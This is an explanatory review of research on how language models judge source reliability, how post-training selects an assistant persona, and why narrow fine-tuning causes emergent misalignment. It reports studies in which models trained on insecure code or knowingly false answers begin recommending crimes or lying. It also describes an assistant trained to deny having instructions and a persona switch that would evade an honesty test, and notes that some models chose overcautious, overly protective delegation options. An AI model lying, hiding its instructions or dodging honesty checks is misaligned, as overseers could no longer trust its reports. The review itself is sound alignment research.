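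Five questions sounds like very little evidence, compared with the 13 claims an ideal reader needs to tell a 90% reliable source from a 60% reliable one. But the peers here differ far more, and the questions have more options. Suppose a model would get 80% of ten-option questions right by itself, as GPT-5-mini did on one of the two test sets. Its own answer matches that of a perfect peer 80% of the time. It matches that of a peer who picks wrong options at random only when both make the same mistake, or 2.2% of the time. One match is therefore worth

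$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.022}\approx3.6\text{ nats}$$

which is already more than 19 to 1. Telling apart two sources of similar quality would be much harder, and so would judging one on a subject the model doesn't know.

Identifying the right peer didn't guarantee the right answer. In one setting, three peers argued for wrong answers and a fourth was always right. When given the peers' answers without their reasoning, GPT-5.2 still got 10 of 90 questions wrong after naming one peer as the most trustworthy. Gemini 3 Flash got two wrong.

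These results show that recent models can infer reliability from claims when prompted to. They give less evidence about whether models do so unprompted, because in the main comparison the frontier models either saw no record or had a separate step for analysing it. The peers also had names and answered the same questions, whereas an ordinary document usually has one unnamed author and no others to compare.

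### Carrying a record to a new subject

The persona hypothesis requires reliability to carry over from one subject to another. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested this with two villagers in a fictional valley who forecast the level of a river for 20 weeks. The prompt listed each forecast beside the outcome. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10. An ideal reader who starts with a uniform prior over reliabilities would give them probabilities of 19/22 and 11/22 of being right next time, a gap of 36 percentage points. Across six models, the gap on new forecasts ranged from 16 points in Llama-3.3-70B to 41 in Qwen3.5-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was closest to the ideal, at 38.

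Guan then had the villagers explain local events, such as a recurring summer fever. Five of the models gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points when the explanation was natural, such as nearby goat pens, and at most 6 points when it involved spirits. Llama gave the forecaster almost no advantage for either kind. The difference is partly a floor effect, because the models already rated the spiritual explanations very unlikely. But it remained in four of those five models in a version where the model played a villager in a world with spirits.

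The better forecaster's advantage on natural explanations also depended on how the forecaster explained the method. It shrank by 5 to 18 points when the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, although the record was identical. A single reliability score would not account for this drop. The models seem to treat a record as evidence of a particular kind of competence, which is sensible, but it means that a source's accuracy on one subject may add little to its credibility on another.

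### Records, summaries and decisions

A list of results and a summary of it should have the same effect on a reader. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future* with coin tosses, which have the same mathematics as a source's true and false claims. They gave nine open models either a list of 64 tosses or just the counts of heads and tails, then measured how far new tosses moved the models' estimates. An ideal reader would give the old evidence the same weight as 64 new tosses in both cases. The models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the counts the weight of 9 to 151, and the largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, they gave both forms the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. The two-step procedure of Zhou and colleagues may work for a similar reason.

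So a model may trust a source quite differently depending on whether it reads "right on 58 of 64 questions" or the list of 64 results. Doubt about a source should also reduce the weight of its evidence by more than one might guess. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) calculates that telling an ideal reader that a task description is only 50% reliable cuts its value from about 35 worked examples to about 6, so a model that only halved the weight would be far too trusting.

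A model also has to make good decisions based on its estimates of reliability. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to delegate work to an imperfect partner, check it, help or take over. The prompts stated the rules of the partner's behaviour and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

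The models' mistakes were often overly cautious choices. In one case, the best policy was to keep a partner's basic contract after a success and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. They responded to the evidence but paid for too much protection both times. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact posterior probabilities, which corrected some mistakes but caused new ones.

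## The assistant as an author: post-training and a model's own words as evidence

Most people use language models as chatbots, which speak as a single assistant. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text that people wrote. In post-training, it learns from example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and then from rewards or preference ratings for answers, which are often its own.

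Post-training fits the theory of hidden sources less well. Apart from earlier chatbots, no assistant like the one it produces wrote any of the pretraining text, and Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a source whose prior is zero. Training on rewards also favours the highest-scoring answer, which may not be the most probable continuation. And once the assistant begins to respond, most of the text it conditions on may be its own.

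### Post-training as the choice of a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the network learned to imitate in pretraining. The formal statement of the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. If $c$ is a candidate character, and the examples pair prompts $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, this amounts to

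$$p(c\mid\text{examples})\;\propto\;p(c)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

Post-training shifts the model's distribution over characters toward those that would have given the training answers. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further. On this view, fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers selected a truthful character.

A developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to pretend it has none, or to say that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the secret, but only a character willing to lie would give the first. Marks and colleagues therefore predict that training on the first answer makes the assistant more willing to lie in general.

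The main rival view is that rewards can build behaviour that resembles no character in the training text. Networks that began with random weights have learned superhuman chess through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. In a discussion of the persona selection model, one commenter expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the assistant gradually, for example by changing what counts as "honest" so that honesty interferes less with the task. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and whether that share will shrink as developers scale up post-training.

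One of their experiments rules out the strictest version of their view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin toss. Heads meant that the assistant would solve a probability puzzle, and tails meant that it would help to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same network before post-training typically gave the two outcomes even odds. If post-training had only taught the network who the assistant is, its predictions about a user's coin should not have changed.

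### Characters in the pretraining text

If post-training selects a character, the network should represent character traits before post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for representations of evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B. Each version continued stories about a man called Alex, who was described as either having a trait or lacking it. For each trait, the researchers took the difference between the average internal activity in the two cases.

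The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour developed most slowly and barely emerged by the end. Adding an early direction to the finished chatbot's activations made it express the trait more, even though the early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. So post-training reuses at least some structure from pretraining. But the stories stated what Alex was like, and honesty was not one of the traits, so these results are not evidence that the model infers a speaker's honesty from ordinary text.

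In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to put the right character into the pretraining text by adding first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents. Another model wrote the reflections from a list of principles, and a special marker introduced each one. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. Post-training then used the same marker and a similar voice to tie the assistant to the character behind the reflections.

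The largest networks had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Those that were trained on reflections from the start followed the principles best and chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Among 16 values, they ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other networks favoured learning and creativity. The rankings come from the probabilities the networks gave to the options in written dilemmas, so they measure which values a network favours, not how often it tells the truth. The benefits shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the character.

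Timing made a large difference. A network that saw the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than the network that had seen them from the start, but it followed the principles less well and did no better on the dilemmas than networks without reflections. Both networks learned from the same set of tokens, although the one that saw the reflections late also reread the annotated documents. Order wouldn't matter to a Bayesian reader, so this training can't be Bayesian updating in the strict sense. Marks and colleagues also think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply conditions a predictor on new evidence.

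### Narrow training and broad misalignment

The most discussed evidence for character selection is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour well beyond that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. We would expect this if the code is evidence about its author, because a helpful teacher would also write insecure code on request.

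A critic of the persona selection model objects that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as well. If a model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, they could have said that it correctly inferred a careless author, since most people who write insecure code aren't malicious. Marks and colleagues reply that the security holes in the training examples look deliberate, because they were added for no apparent reason.

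The base rate matters less than the critic suggests. Suppose careless programmers are 100 times as common as malicious ones, but a malicious one is 1% more likely to write each example. The base rate favours carelessness by 4.6 nats, but 6,000 examples would favour malice by 60 nats if they were independent. The conclusion therefore depends more on which kind of author fits the examples better, even slightly, and neither side has measured that. The examples are far from independent, however, as one commenter estimates that about a sixth of them make the same change to file permissions.

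The rates of misalignment don't settle the question either. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. An ideal reader of the fine-tuning data might be certain that the author was malicious, but a malicious author could still answer most questions normally.

Nadaf tested whether the broad change depends on a representation of the speaker that exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers, preceded by an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Because the answers were identical, differences in the model's internal activity reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of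 misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good causal evidence that the directions matter, but the intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to play a bad adviser. In Nadaf's version of the insecure code experiment, explaining the code as teaching material did not reduce misalignment. Between 4.5% and 8.0% of answers were misaligned after training with that explanation, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the same code without it.

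The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the kind of text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed the rate of misalignment by strengthening or weakening internal features linked to deception, manipulation and similar traits. But fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The theory can accommodate this, since a document is evidence about whoever wrote it, while an answer in the assistant's format is evidence about the assistant. Training on a bad author's documents therefore isn't enough to make the assistant resemble that author.

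Some of the evidence also fits simpler explanations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The spread of misalignment therefore depends on structure that was already there, but this structure could be similarity between questions rather than a model of the speaker. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of internal activity, and studies the similarity of representations instead.

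### A predictor that reads its own output

A chatbot writes one token at a time and reads each one back before choosing the next. To see what this does to its inference about the source, take an ideal predictor that gives 70% probability to a source that is right 90% of the time and 30% to one that is right half the time. Its first claim is true with probability

$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=0.78$$

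The predictor's probability for the reliable source rises to 81% if the claim turns out true and drops to 32% if it turns out false. Its expected value is still 70%, as the martingale property requires. But the next claim has an 82% chance of being true after a true claim and a 63% chance after a false one, so one mistake makes another more likely.

As the text gets longer, each run settles on one source. Sampling from the mixture one claim at a time gives the same distribution of texts as picking a source at the start and writing everything as that source would. About 30% of runs therefore end with the predictor assigning a probability of almost 1 to the source being unreliable, and half of the further claims it generates are false. In those runs, the odds that the source is unreliable reach 19 to 1 after seven or eight claims on average, although the predictor receives no new information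 about the world.

The result depends on how the predictor chooses its words. If it always writes the more probable kind of claim, its first claim is true. Each true claim makes the reliable source more probable, so the next claim is also true. After four claims, the predictor gives the reliable source odds of more than 19 to 1, again without having learned anything. The same process would make it settle on a falsehood if unreliable sources were common enough and usually repeated the same myth.

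### Why a model's own actions are not evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. When the model only watches the expert, it can correctly infer from the expert's choice where the prize is.

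Now the model has to choose a box itself without knowing where the prize is, so it picks one at random. In its training data, the expert always opened the box with the prize. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, even though it will be right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The remedy is to leave the model's own actions out of the evidence. Let $\theta$ be the position of the prize, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model then observes. The two ways of updating are

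$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation do(*a*) means that the model set the action itself. The second formula drops the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, which is the probability of the choice given each position of the prize. The model still learns about the prize's position from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice to open that box.

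Much the same applies to confident text. People who state an exact date of birth have usually looked it up. If a model guesses a date and then treats the guess as if such a person had written it, the guess becomes good evidence for the date, and the model can build on it. The report by Ortega and colleagues opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps saying that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it.

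But whether the remedy applies depends on when the hidden quantity is fixed. The prize was in its box before the model chose, just as a person's date of birth is fixed before anyone writes about it, but nobody settles in advance which character is speaking in a new text. Ortega and colleagues note that if the action comes first and determines the hidden quantity, the model should count the action as evidence. So it could be reasonable for a model to infer from its own rude sentence that it is playing a rude character, but still a mistake to infer from its own guess that the guess is right.

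Ignoring its own claims wouldn't make the predictor in the earlier example more accurate on average either. It would keep assigning the reliable source a probability of 70%, so each claim would be true with probability 78%. The errors would be spread over all the runs instead of concentrated in 30% of them.

A model can treat its own words differently only if it can recognise them. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries without saying who had written them. The model claimed its own summaries with a probability of 85% to 88% and those by people with a probability near zero. It denied writing most of the summaries it had written in the role of a pirate, but it claimed those by its own base model with similar confidence, even though it hadn't written them as the assistant. It seems to recognise a style it could have produced,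 but this doesn't show that it gives its own claims less weight as evidence.

### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The score for a turn depended only on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so a wrong total didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

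They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. But models that reasoned in writing before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes, perhaps because they worked out each step afresh.

An ideal predictor would also make more errors after seeing errors, so that part of the result fits the idea that the models are inferring something about the source. The models' average accuracy also fell as the task went on, which fits less well, because an ideal predictor's average over many runs would stay level. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so they had little room to improve. Their accuracy fell somewhat even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the text seems to cause some errors by itself.

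Serval (2026) examined a simpler kind of error in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B processed a long series of records and numbered each one. Without intervention, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's own history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

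The model had access to every record and could have counted them again. It apparently relied on its last answer, which Ortega and colleagues warn against, although a habit of adding one to the previous number would produce the same result. Neither experiment establishes that a model that detects its own mistakes then represents itself as a careless author. To test that, researchers could insert arithmetic errors and check whether the model then makes more errors in history or geography.

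### False statements a model doesn't believe

An assistant can say something false without being dishonest, either because it doesn't know the truth or because it has learned the falsehood thoroughly, as the models of Slocum and colleagues did. The important question for the theory is whether training a model to contradict what it represents as true makes the assistant dishonest in general.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. At the mildest level, a trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and at the highest it might have the tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Among models trained on the mathematics answers, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at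 the highest. The models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

Very wrong answers are also more absurd, and that absurdity, rather than belief, could explain the result. The researchers therefore also taught the model one false claim at a time. They generated the training answers using one of two instructions, then removed the instruction before training. One instruction told the model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true.

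For 11 of the 12 facts, training on answers from the imagined world caused less misalignment than training on the plain assertions. Among models trained on the plain assertions, those whose internal activity still favoured the true fact were the most misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. This is close to what Marks and colleagues predict, since a model that keeps asserting what it believes to be false is lying.

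However, misalignment relates to the measure of belief in opposite ways in the two halves of the study. In the single-fact experiments, misalignment was highest where a truth probe still clearly separated the true fact from the false one. With the graded answers, the probe separated true from false less well as the answers became more wrong and misalignment rose. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues interpret both patterns as inconsistency between the model's statements and its internal states, but the probe and the multiple-choice test can't both be straightforward measures of what the model believes. The persona directions don't resolve this, because the two kinds of false-fact data looked equally dishonest by that measure, although one caused more misalignment.

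Training a model on other falsehoods has little effect on the rest of its behavior. In another experiment, Qwen 2.5 32B guessed the gender of bloggers from their posts and was wrong 29% of the time. Fine-tuning it on its own wrong answers had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests as fine-tuning it on its right ones. Researchers also selected persuasive wrong answers. For these, a probe of the model's activity before it answered recovered the true gender 74% of the time. Training on them had only a weak effect elsewhere and didn't make the model lie more under pressure on the MASK benchmark.

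The theory of hidden sources may explain why the two results differ. A sincere speaker can easily misjudge a blogger's gender, so a wrong answer may come from poor judgement as easily as from a lie. Even a long list of wrong guesses could come from someone who sincerely relies on misleading cues. Hardly anyone is sincerely wrong about where the Eiffel Tower is. If a sincere speaker gets that wrong once in a thousand times and a liar nearly always does, each false answer adds about 6.9 nats of evidence that the speaker is lying. The reader can separate honesty from competence here because almost everyone knows famous facts. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying how easily a sincere person could make each mistake.

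Even a reliable measure of belief might miss some deception. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth. A test like MASK would get Bob's answer every time and detect no dishonesty, even though the network could have given Alice's.
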